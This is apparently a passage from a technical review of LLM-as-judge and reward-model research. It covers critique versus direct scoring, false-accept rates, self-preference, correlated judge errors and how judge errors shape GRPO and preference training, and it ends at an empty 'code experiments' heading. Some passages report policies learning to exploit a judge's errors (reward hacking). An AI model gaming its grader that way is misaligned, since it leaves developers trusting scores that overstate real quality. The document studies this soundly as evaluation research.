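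Wu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training one Qwen3 model to judge both with and without reasoning first. The model first learned to name the better answer with its first token. Through group-relative training, it then learned to reason before deciding whenever the prompt ended with the word "tie". The reward in this second round was 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 77.6% over the three test sets when it answered at once and 84.2% when it reasoned first. A 4-billion-parameter version went from 76.9% to 81.5%. Part of the gap may come from the second round of training, which rewarded only the reasoned verdicts.

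On JudgeBench, reasoning changed the larger model's immediate verdict from wrong to right in 25.7% of all cases and from right to wrong in 18.1%.

Lee and colleagues trained several judges from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 43,000 or so examples. One scores directly through a numeric layer. Another writes a critique and then a score from 0 to 10 as text. Their own judge, LatentRM, writes the same kind of critique but passes it to a numeric layer. To address the second weakness, training gives a critique a higher reward when the numeric layer, with that critique as input, assigns a higher probability to the correct ranking. The table shows accuracy on test sets unlike the training data. PPE Correctness is a set of difficult problems whose answers a program can check.

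| Test | Direct numeric score | Critique, then written score | Critique, then numeric layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench: chat | 71.9% | 75.0% | 78.5% |
| RM-Bench: math | 71.1% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| RM-Bench: code | 65.0% | 66.4% | 66.8% |
| RM-Bench: safety | 94.8% | 93.1% | 95.1% |
| PPE Correctness: math | 76.1% | 85.6% | 92.7% |
| PPE Correctness: code | 59.5% | 50.0% | 61.6% |
| PPE Correctness: following instructions | 64.1% | 52.3% | 55.4% |

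Critiques improve accuracy greatly in math, moderately in chat and hardly at all in code and safety. On instructions with precise requirements, the direct scorer is clearly better. On RM-Bench, the advantage of critiques also comes from pairs with misleading style, where LatentRM scores 81.3% and the direct scorer 61.6%. On the easy pairs, the direct scorer leads 86.7% to 83.5%.

The direct scorer ranked answers better than the judge with written scores on data like its training set, but not on unfamiliar data, which suggests that it had learned superficial patterns. However, the direct scorer saw one answer at a time, while the other two judges saw all the candidates together, and each result comes from a single training run.

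### When a critique makes the score worse

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that writing a critique first often made scores less accurate. They had GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters score answers from 1 to 9, with or without a brief explanation first. They calculated the score in two ways, as the most likely number and as the average of all nine numbers weighted by their probabilities, which is G-Eval's method.

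With the weighted average, direct scoring won 30 of 40 comparisons. These covered the four judges, two formats (one answer per prompt or both together) and five test categories, four from RewardBench and one from MT-Bench.

The researchers' explanation is that writing commits the judge to one view of the answer. Before writing, the judge may spread its probability over several scores. Once it has written that an answer is accurate but lacks detail, it may put nearly all of the probability on one score. Consistent with this, when GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers one at a time, the standard deviation of its score probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one.

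A small example shows what gets lost. Suppose a judge gives answer A probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for the scores 6, 7 and 8, and gives answer B probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The likeliest score is 7 for both, so they tie. The weighted averages differ:

$$A: \; 0.1 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 7 + 0.3 \times 8 = 7.2$$

$$B: \; 0.3 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 7 + 0.1 \times 8 = 6.8$$

If an explanation puts almost all of the probability on a score of 7 in both cases, both averages end up near 7.0 and the judge's slight preference for A disappears.

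Different critiques of the same answer may lead to different scores. Suppose each critique makes the judge certain of one score, and critiques lead to 6, 7 and 8 with the same probabilities as in direct scoring. With one critique per answer, A then scores higher than B 45% of the time, ties 42% of the time and scores lower 13% of the time. Averaging the scores from many critiques would give 7.2 and 6.8 again, but the judge could have produced those numbers in a single pass. A critique is worth the extra computation only if it reveals something the judge misses in a single pass and so shifts the probabilities toward the right score.

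Ties like this are common. When Llama-3.1-8B scored directly, its most likely score was the same for both answers in 35% of RewardBench pairs. The weighted average picked the better answer in 69% of those ties. A finer scale from 1 to 99 reduced ties only to 24%, and for GPT-4o it increased them from 17% to 20%.

Using the average score instead of the most likely one can reverse the effect of an explanation. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers one at a time, an explanation raised accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1% with the most likely score but lowered it from 88.0% to 87.4% with the average. Llama was more accurate without an explanation with both scores, by 2.6 points with the most likely score and 6.6 points with the average.

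Wang, Zhang and Choi tried only one explanation prompt per format, didn't average over several explanations, and didn't train any judges. Their result also depends on the judges giving scores. When the judges had to name the better answer instead, the smaller ones often did worse without an explanation. Prometheus-2, an open model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench.

### Getting a fine score out of a critique

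A judge can write a critique and still give a finely graded score. LatentRM does this with a numeric layer, and the table above shows what that layer adds to a written score. The token probabilities that follow the critique can also be trained to give such a score.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, take this second route. Their starting point is a flaw in the usual reward, which is 1 when the judge's score equals the label and 0 otherwise. If the label is 5, a judge that answers 4 earns no more than one that answers 1. A critique that leaves the judge 90% sure of the correct score also earns no more than one that leaves it 80% sure. REAL replaces this with

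$$-(\hat{y} - y^*)^2 + \lambda \log p(y^*)$$

where *y\** is the label, *ŷ* is the weighted average of the possible scores after the critique, *p(y\*)* is the probability of the correct score, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term penalizes large misses more than small ones, and both terms change when the probabilities change, even if the likeliest score stays the same.

The researchers tested this on four sets of rated answers by measuring the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral judge started with an average correlation of 0.632. Training with the usual reward raised it to 0.641, and training with REAL raised it to 0.679. Qwen3-32B reached 0.710 with REAL, compared with 0.626 after supervised training alone. The study did not compare these judges with a direct scorer, so a judge might reach some of this accuracy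 without writing a critique.

Taking the weighted average adds little if the judge hasn't been trained for it. Without this training, taking the average after a critique raised the correlation from 0.512 to 0.521 for the Mistral model and from 0.436 to 0.437 for Qwen3-8B. One would expect such small gains if the critique had already concentrated the probability on one score.

Averaging over several critiques has also helped less than theory predicts. Ankner and colleagues sampled up to 16 critiques per answer, but this improved accuracy only in RewardBench's reasoning category, by at most 0.70 points for the smaller judge and 0.49 for the larger. Accuracy rose steadily with more critiques only on solutions of one or two sentences, and on longer ones it declined after eight critiques. For REAL, averaging four critiques raised the correlation from 0.679 to 0.681, and ten gave no further gain.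 One judge's critiques of the same answer probably share most of their mistakes, so averaging does little to cancel them out.

### Which tasks and which judges benefit

Critiques help most when the judge has steps to verify, and this is the clearest pattern across studies. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3 judges of three sizes with their reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning improved accuracy most, relative to the extra compute it used, in math and coding. In safety and factual knowledge, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In the individual cases the researchers examined, reasoning made no difference when the better answer was obvious, and it led to worse judgments when the judge brought in considerations irrelevant to the request. These judges wrote a short explanation even with reasoning off, so the study compares long reasoning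 with short reasoning.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran a similar test on RewardBench and showed the judge each pair of responses in both orders. With reasoning on, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge improved from 77.1% to 96.1% in the reasoning category but only from 95.1% to 96.1% in ordinary chat. Accuracy on chat pairs chosen for their difficulty rose from 60.1% to 78.8%, so the benefit doesn't depend only on whether the task is math or conversation. Many of those pairs set correctness against style, and the judge can check correctness. In safety, reasoning raised accuracy from 84.2% to 87.7%, but a written rubric without reasoning raised it to 95.3%. The rubric gave the judge the list of conditions that largely makes up a safety policy.

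The type of task can't fully explain the difference between the studies, because Wang, Zhang and Choi found direct scoring more accurate even in RewardBench's reasoning category. Llama's accuracy there was 70.2% with an explanation and 81.9% without, using one answer per prompt and the weighted average. The most likely reason is training. Qwen3 has learned to work through problems at length, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that this skill carries over to judging without any special training. The models in the earlier study wrote only a brief explanation, which may have been long enough to commit them to a score but too short to check the solution. The Qwen3 studies also counted only the judge's written verdict. A judge that didn't reason first might have done better if the researchers had used its token probabilities.

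Training a model specifically to judge can make it less accurate. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the judge with written scores from 77.8% to 81.3% on RM-Bench but lowered it from 67.2% to 64.0% on PPE Correctness. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a study of judges that read images as well as text, found that reinforcement learning on narrow data did not improve judging of reasoning tasks, while models with broad reasoning training did improve.

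Evidence is mixed on whether larger judges gain less from writing a critique first. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that larger judges had less room to improve because they were already more accurate without long reasoning, and *Multi-Crit* also reports limited gains for larger models. But Ankner and colleagues found a slightly bigger gain at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion. On some tasks, reasoning may not be enough to make very small judges accurate. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters stayed below 50% on difficult chat and safety pairs even with reasoning on. The text-only comparisons from 2026 tested judges only up to 8 billion parameters, so the gain for today's strongest judges is uncertain.

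### What the extra accuracy costs

A fair test gives the direct scorer as much computation as the critique-based scorer, and Jayarao and colleagues come closest to doing this. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy by 10.5 points and took 1.8 times as much computation as a quick verdict. Combining three quick verdicts took three times as much and gained less than one point. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt took about eight times as much and gained 4.5 points. The best alternative, showing the judge a reference answer from a stronger model, gained about six points, with the judge itself using 1.4 times as much computation.

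The difference that reasoning makes is much larger by other measures. The 1.8 figure includes the work of reading the prompt and both answers, which the judge has to do with or without reasoning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning used between 3.4 and 11.2 times as many tokens, depending on the data. Wu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge took about 0.12 seconds to give a one-token verdict and 27 seconds to give a reasoned one, about 230 times as long.

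Developers can also spend their budget on more training data for a direct scorer. One of the Skywork direct scorers uses the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base as the reasoning judge but was trained on 20 million annotations, compared with the judge's 20,000 pairs. It averages 83.2% on the three test sets, one point below the judge, and scores slightly higher on RewardBench and JudgeBench. The judge leads clearly on RM-Bench, at 88.2% to 82.6%.

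A judge can save compute by reasoning only when necessary. Wu and colleagues let their judge stop after one token if its probabilities showed enough confidence. This saved 22.5% of the tokens and left average accuracy at 84.3%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the prompt and answers which pairs need reasoning. On data like its training set, this matched and often beat reasoning about every pair, with roughly half the compute. Better selection could raise accuracy much more. If Wu and colleagues' judge always used whichever mode gave the right answer, it would score 90.3% on JudgeBench instead of 73.0%.

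## How often do LLM judges err, and in which direction?

LLM judges usually err by accepting bad answers, while rule-based checkers, which compare an answer with a key, mostly err by rejecting good ones. A judge's error rate depends on how hard the problem is, which model wrote the answer and how closely that model is related to the judge.

### Measured rates

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured false acceptances and false rejections on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems with known answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the LLM judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones.

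One number, *J*, combines the two rates:

$$J = \text{share of good answers accepted} - \text{share of bad answers accepted}$$

*J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts carry no information about the answers. It is about 0.50 (0.838 − 0.336) for the LLM judge on MATH-500 and about 0.90 for the checker. The table adds three more measurements from the survey by Gupta and Joshi.

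| Grader | What it graded | False accepts | False rejects | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | MATH-500 answers | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 answers | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a direct scorer | Answers, with the wrong ones made by corrupting text | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak rubric judge | Single criteria, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak rubric judge | Single criteria, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

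These rows are only roughly comparable. The MATH-500 rates are measured against an answer key, while the rubric rates are measured against the verdicts of a panel of stronger models, which are sometimes wrong. AceMath-7B-RM errs mainly by rejecting correct answers. Lowering its score cutoff would reduce these false rejects but could add false accepts.

Grading programs can also err by accepting wrong answers. Unit tests, for example, often accept incorrect code because they don't cover every case. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends on what a grader checks and who built it, not on whether it is a program or a model. Some LLM judges accept answers that are empty or purely formulaic.

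How much a judge's errors matter depends on how many of the answers are correct. Suppose the LLM judge above grades 100 answers, of which 50 are correct. It accepts about 42 correct answers and 17 wrong ones, so 71% of the accepted answers are correct. On harder problems, where perhaps only 10 of the 100 are correct, a judge with the same error rates accepts about 8 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, so only 22% of the accepted answers are correct.

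### Correct answers in the wrong format

Rule-based checkers reject good answers mainly because they don't recognize equivalent forms such as "1/2" and "0.5". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three popular checkers on a reasoning model's answers to problems from four math training sets. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers. On a more varied set of general science questions, one checker accepted only 47% of the correct answers.

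A checker's settings can matter as much as its design. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and tested whether checkers still accepted them. Across 307,420 verdicts, two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the cases. Gupta and Joshi report that the four configurations in this audit accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. One of them also systematically accepted wrong answers that were off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or larger.

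LLM judges can recover many correct answers that a checker has rejected, but they also accept some wrong ones. Huang and colleagues gave several models the answer key and the answers that one checker had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model recognized 59% of the correct answers among them, but 21% of the answers it accepted were wrong. The best specially trained judge recognized 86%, and 10% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

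### Rubric items that judges disagree about

Without an answer key, researchers need another way to decide which verdicts are errors. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this for single rubric criteria, such as whether an answer keeps to a required format. Four judges first graded each answer against its whole list of criteria. The researchers dropped every criterion on which all four agreed and had the judges grade the remaining ones again, one at a time. Criteria on which the judges now agreed became the easy part of the test set. For the others, two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' explanations and gave their own verdicts. Criteria on which these two models agreed became the hard part, which has 1,452 items, and the researchers discarded the rest.

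On the hard part, the balanced accuracy of 12 judges ranged from 55.65% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.81% for o3. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet, so guessing gets 50%. The corresponding range of *J* is 0.11 to 0.70. GPT-4o, which many instruction-following tests use as a judge, scored 55.97% on the hard part and 84.41% on the easy part.

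These scores describe the most contested criteria and are of little use for assessing everyday grading, because the selection removed everything the first four judges found obvious. The ranking also favors o3, which helped write the labels. On a sample of 160 items from both parts, human annotators agreed with the labels 85.0% of the time, so some apparent errors are probably mistakes in the labels.

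Judges also differ in how lenient they are. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same model's answers on all criteria in one pass, without written reasoning. GPT-4o scored the answers at 80% and GPT-5.1 at 55%. When the judges graded each criterion separately and reasoned first, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%. Changing the judge can therefore change scores considerably even when the answers stay the same.

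### The same judge with a stronger writer

A judge that catches most of a weak model's mistakes may miss most of a strong model's. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and grade one another's solutions. The judges reasoned in writing before each verdict and did not see the correct answer. On the same set of math problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, and 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

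The reason seems to be the kind of mistake each model makes. Weak models contradict themselves or make visible slips. A strong model may overlook a case near the start and then reason correctly from there, so its solution is consistent but wrong. Zhou and colleagues had another model look for surface errors in the solutions, and it found fewer in those from stronger solvers.

Problem difficulty mainly affects false rejects. Gupta and Joshi report from the same study that judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, and their own solution is more likely to be wrong on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues found a mistake in the judge's own solution in 39.1% of false rejects on hard problems. This is an important cause, but it leaves more than half of these errors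 unexplained. The share of wrong answers that judges caught did not vary consistently with difficulty.

A more capable judge is not always much better at grading. On problems of medium difficulty, accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own ability to solve them, but on hard math problems balanced accuracy leveled off at about 65%. GPT-4o was also little better than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at filtering the answers of strong solvers, because both missed so many of the errors.

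These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates don't apply to the best current judges. But Zhou and colleagues found the same patterns when they also tested reasoning models, although longer reasoning improved the results. The patterns matter for reinforcement learning because the policy improves during training while the judge usually stays the same. Gupta and Joshi mention a judge of individual reasoning steps that lost accuracy as training went on, but they regard a similar loss as a hypothesis for judges that compare answers with a key.

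Rule-based checkers have a similar problem, but they err by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues found that one popular checker rejected more correct answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones. The strong models solve more of the complex problems, whose answers are harder for fixed rules to match.

### When the judge wrote the answer

Researchers have often found that LLM judges prefer their own answers to those of other models, a tendency called *self-preference*. Some of this preference is justified, because a strong model's answers are often better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated justified from unjustified self-preference by using tasks with known answers. They had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models. On math problems that only one of the two models had solved,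 Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when only the other model's answer was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

The second figure looks like a bias toward the judge's own work, but it has another possible explanation. A judge that got a problem wrong probably doesn't understand it, and might prefer a wrong answer from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They then subtracted the judge's preference for the other model's answer from its preference for its own:

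$$\text{self-preference} = p(\text{choose own wrong answer}) - p(\text{choose another's wrong answer})$$

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1%. This was 20.0 points higher than for other models' wrong answers, so more than half of the apparent bias was unrelated to authorship. The result is based on only 20 questions that the model got wrong. Across 37,448 comparisons with many judges and tasks, 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after correcting for this. The remainder was larger for some of the bigger models, but GPT-4 chose its own inferior news summaries less often than similar ones by other models.

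The correction shows whether judges favor their own writing, but it doesn't make them more accurate. A judge will wrongly accept outputs from a policy that shares its misunderstandings, whether or not it favors its own writing. The correction may also remove some preferences that matter in practice. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges favor text that is more predictable to them, regardless of who wrote it. Text from a similar model can be very predictable to a judge, as the judge's own text usually is.

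*Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses a different correction, which compares a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted "gold" judgments of the same answers. This accounts for answer quality but still counts ordinary mistakes as self-preference when they favor the judge's own answers.

Self-preference also appears when judges use a rubric. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined it on HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions against written criteria. One small Gemma model overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points, and Gemma judges tended to overrate other Gemma models too. Llama judges showed no strong effect. The bias was comparatively low for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

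Developers often train a smaller "student" model on answers written by a larger one. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that LLM judges favor students whose training data came from the judge itself, a model it descends from, a model descended from it, or another model in the same family. The effect grew with the closeness of the relationship and with the share of model-written text in the student's training data. A developer who trains a policy on one model's answers and then uses that model as the judge therefore risks scores that are too high from the start.

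### Why nine judges are worth about two

Several judges voting can correct one judge's mistakes only if the others don't make the same ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, mostly on language questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the judges were wrong 32.5% of the time on average. All nine were wrong on 51 of these questions, whereas if their errors were independent, this would happen on about one question in 25,000.

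A standard formula from survey statistics converts such overlap into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\varphi}}$$

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same questions. Kohli measured an average of 0.391, which gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} \approx 2.18$$

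If their errors were uncorrelated, the nine judges would be worth nine independent votes. At a correlation of 0.391, 100 judges would be worth only about 2.5 independent votes, and adding more could not raise that above 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was correct on 72.0% of the questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates predicted that the majority would be correct on about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so a unanimous vote is much weaker evidence than it seems.

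Judges from different companies still made similar errors. The pair with the most similar errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.603. Having the judges reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes.

Some of the overlap comes from Kohli's deliberate choice to include many questions on which people disagreed. But even on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, they were worth 1.99 votes, and the panel's accuracy of 92.7% was below the best single judge's 95.5%. Judges may overlap less when they grade long, open-ended answers, which the study didn't test.

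Shared errors are a problem for reference graders too. A reference grader that misses the same flaws as the training judge will confirm the judge's false accepts, even if the two come from different companies.

### What a benchmark of judges can tell

A benchmark can show which judges are too weak to use. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which training with judges of 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse, while training with judges of 92% or more improved it. Among fairly accurate judges, a higher score less reliably predicts a better policy. Huang and colleagues trained a small judge to recognize more correct answers, raising the share it recognized on their test from 49% to 62%. But the policy trained with the new judge learned to exploit that judge's errors, and so scored 55.6% on math tests, compared with 57.3% for the policy trained with the original.

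Benchmarks made of answer pairs also don't show whether a judge tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. Suppose a judge gives a correct answer 0.95 and a wrong one 0.90. It gets full credit for ranking the pair correctly, but with a cutoff of 0.5 it would accept both answers. A high score on RewardBench or RM-Bench is therefore weak evidence of how often the judge would accept a bad answer shown on its own.

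Benchmark labels also limit how accurately judge errors can be measured. RewardBench 2, the 2025 successor to RewardBench, takes some of its labels from language models. Kohli notes that its factuality labels, for example, rely on agreement between GPT-4o and Claude, and therefore used the older RewardBench. If the labeling models make a mistake, the benchmark scores judges that share it as correct and judges that avoid it as wrong. Answer keys and program tests reduce this problem but limit the benchmark to tasks a program can check.

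A benchmark contains a fixed set of answers, often from models weaker than the policy being trained. The results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that such a benchmark will overstate how many of the policy's errors the judge can catch. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false accepts and false rejects separately on the policy's own answers, at the start and end of training.

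## How does a wrong verdict change what the model learns?

A wrong verdict rewards a bad answer or penalizes a good one, but a policy learns from the combined effect of many thousands of verdicts. If a judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is good or bad, group-relative training still pushes the policy in the right direction on average, but more weakly. Other training methods respond differently to the same mistakes. The result for group-relative training fails when mistakes also depend on another feature of the answer, such as its opening phrase.

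### The arithmetic for one group

Let *q* be 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. The reward *r* is 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Call the judge's false-accept rate *a* and its false-reject rate *b*. A bad answer then earns *a* on average, and a good one earns 1 − *b*. One formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid q] = a + (1 - a - b)\,q = a + Jq$$

The factor 1 − *a* − *b* is the judge's *J*, since 1 − *b* is the share of good answers it accepts. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) derive the same relation for a whole prompt, whose expected reward is the false-accept rate plus *J* times the true share of good answers.

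On average the group's mean reward is *a* + *J* times its mean quality, so the *a* cancels when group-relative training subtracts that mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_i - \bar r] = J\,(q_i - \bar q)$$

This is the signal a perfect judge would give, multiplied by *J*. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Correct Is Not Enough* that adding the same constant to every score in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, and the cancellation here is one case of this.

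Suppose the policy writes eight answers, two of them good, and the judge accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, so *J*, the difference between those rates, is 0.7. On average, the judge accepts three answers, 1.8 good and 1.2 bad, so 40% of the accepted answers are bad and the mean reward is 0.375. A good answer's expected reward is 0.9, which is 0.525 above the mean, and a bad answer's is 0.2, which is 0.175 below it. With a perfect judge, the mean would be 0.25, and a good answer's reward would be 0.75 above it and a bad answer's 0.25 below. The judge's errors shrink both differences to 0.7 of those values without changing their signs.

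Single groups are noisier than the average. If the mistakes are independent, the judge gets all eight verdicts right only 21% of the time. When it accepts both good answers and one bad one, all three receive the same positive advantage, so the update reinforces the bad answer as much as the good ones. Updates from other groups correct this, because the judge rejects similar bad answers four times out of five.

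Grading errors within a group are often correlated because the answers respond to the same prompt and tend to share a format. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured this with rule-based checkers on 24,998 groups of eight answers to math problems. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53, which makes eight verdicts equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Some of this correlation may reflect the difficulty of the prompt. The formula for the expected signal doesn't require independent errors, but correlated errors have to average out across prompts, since the other seven answers in a group do little to cancel a mistake.

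### What dividing by the spread adds

The factor *J* is exact only before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, as Gupta and Joshi point out. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that in large groups the expected advantage of a good answer exceeds that of a bad one by

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{m(1-m)}$$

where *m* is the share of answers that the judge accepts. With a quarter of the answers good, a perfect judge gives a gap of 1/0.433, or 2.31. The judge in the example gives 0.7/0.484, or 1.45, which is 63% of full strength. The loss is larger than *J* alone would suggest because the false accepts move *m* closer to one half, where yes-or-no rewards vary most, so GRPO divides by a larger number.

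For the group of eight, the expected advantage, averaged over every possible set of verdicts, is +1.14 for good answers and −0.38 for bad ones. With a perfect judge, the values would be +1.73 and −0.58, so the judge's errors reduce the signal to about 66% of its full strength.

### The same verdicts in imitation and in pairs

A developer can also use rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the policy only on the accepted answers. Here 40% of those answers are bad, compared with 75% of the policy's own output. But rejection sampling has no way to counteract a false accept, whereas in group-relative training each rejection of a similar answer does so.

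Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, measured the harm from such copying. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on sets of 1,300 programs it had written, and varied the share that passed all the tests. A fully correct set raised the success rate on 470 unseen problems by 7.39 points, a half-correct set by 3.59 and a quarter-correct set by 1.89. The gain is almost exactly proportional to the share of correct programs, so a set that is 60% correct, as in the example, should produce about 60% of the gain from a fully correct set.

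False rejects had almost no effect on the success rate in these experiments. Hiding three quarters of the correct programs lowered it by 0.03 points, whereas filling a quarter of the training set with wrong programs lowered it by 1.58. However, the researchers kept the size of the training set and each problem's share of examples fixed. A judge strict enough to reject every program for the hardest problems would remove those problems from training.

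Developers often repeat the process, training on accepted answers and then sampling new ones. If the judge's mistakes fall at random and the policy reproduces exactly the mix it was trained on, each round multiplies the odds of a good answer by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The share of good answers rises from 25% to 60%, then 87%, then 97%. If the judge instead always accepts the same kinds of bad answer and rejects the same kinds of good one, the policy writes only what the judge accepts after one round, so later rounds filter out nothing and the share stays at 60%. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes this kind of loop as a selection process that removes the errors a verifier can detect and keeps the rest.

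Preference training uses verdicts in a third way. The developer pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one, and the policy learns to favor the first. For a pair with one good and one bad answer, and independent mistakes, the judge in the example produces

- the right order when it accepts the good answer and rejects the bad one: 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%
- a tie when it accepts or rejects both: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%
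- the reverse order: 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%

The first figure minus the last is again 0.7, and this difference equals *J* for any judge. If the developer drops the ties, 97% of the remaining good-against-bad pairs are in the right order, but the developer doesn't know which pairs these are. Of the 28 pairs in the group of eight, about 14 get different verdicts on average. In about 62% of these, a good answer ranks above a bad one, in 2% the order is reversed, and in 36% the two answers are equal in quality. The model learns nothing useful from the equal-quality pairs, but if the judge's mistakes are random, these pairs don't favor bad answers either.

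The damage from an error therefore depends on how the developer uses the verdict. The table compares three judges with the same *J* of 0.7, and a quarter of the answers are again good.

| Judge accepts | Bad share of imitated answers | Signal after subtracting the mean | Signal after dividing by the spread (large groups) | Good-against-bad pairs: right / tied / reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of good, 20% of bad | 40% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 72% / 26% / 2% |
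| 70% of good, no bad | 0% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 70% / 30% / 0% |
| All good, 30% of bad | 47% | 0.70 | 0.61 | 70% / 30% / 0% |

For imitation the second judge is far better than the third. For pairs they are equivalent.

### The "Rate or Fate?" model

Rad and colleagues extend this arithmetic from one update to a whole training run, to find out whether judge errors change only the speed of learning (its rate) or also where it ends (its fate). They treat each prompt as a small gambling problem. The policy's possible answers fall into a few recurring approaches, some good and some bad, and training shifts probability among them. With one approach of each kind, the share *p* of bad answers changes over time as

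$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except *J* is positive as long as the policy sometimes gives good answers and sometimes bad ones, so the sign of *J* decides the direction:

- If *J* is above 0, bad answers die out.
- If *J* is 0, there is no systematic change and the policy only drifts.
- If *J* is below 0, bad answers take over and training collapses.

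The factor *p*²(1 − *p*)² is small when nearly all answers are good or nearly all are bad, so change is slow in both cases. It is zero when the policy never produces a good answer, because there is nothing to reinforce. When there are several good approaches, the one that starts out most common eventually replaces the others, even with a perfect judge.

In this model, training with any judge that has a positive *J* reaches the same end point as training with a perfect judge, and errors only slow it down. Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a *J* of 0.5 requires about twice as many training steps. This rule ignores the change in σ, which can make the delay longer or shorter.

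The result assumes that error rates are the same for all good answers and the same for all bad ones, so no style of bad answer passes more often than another. It also assumes small steps, large groups, and fresh answers from the current policy for each update. The error rates may change during training, but the direction holds only while *J* stays positive.

The theoretical model also leaves out the penalty that GRPO normally applies for drifting from the reference model. With this penalty, the policy settles where the reward's push balances the penalty, so a weaker push leaves it closer to the reference model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of GRPO with a fixed penalty, random errors lead to a strictly worse final policy, although it still beats the reference model.

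The loss in accuracy may be large or negligible. In their formula, a policy that starts with 25% good answers and has a very strong penalty (weight 2) ends at about 48% with a perfect judge and 40% with the judge from the example. With a weight of 0.1, both judges bring it to almost 100%. A fixed training budget has a similar effect to a strong penalty, because a run that learns more slowly is less accurate when it stops at the same step.

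### The code experiments

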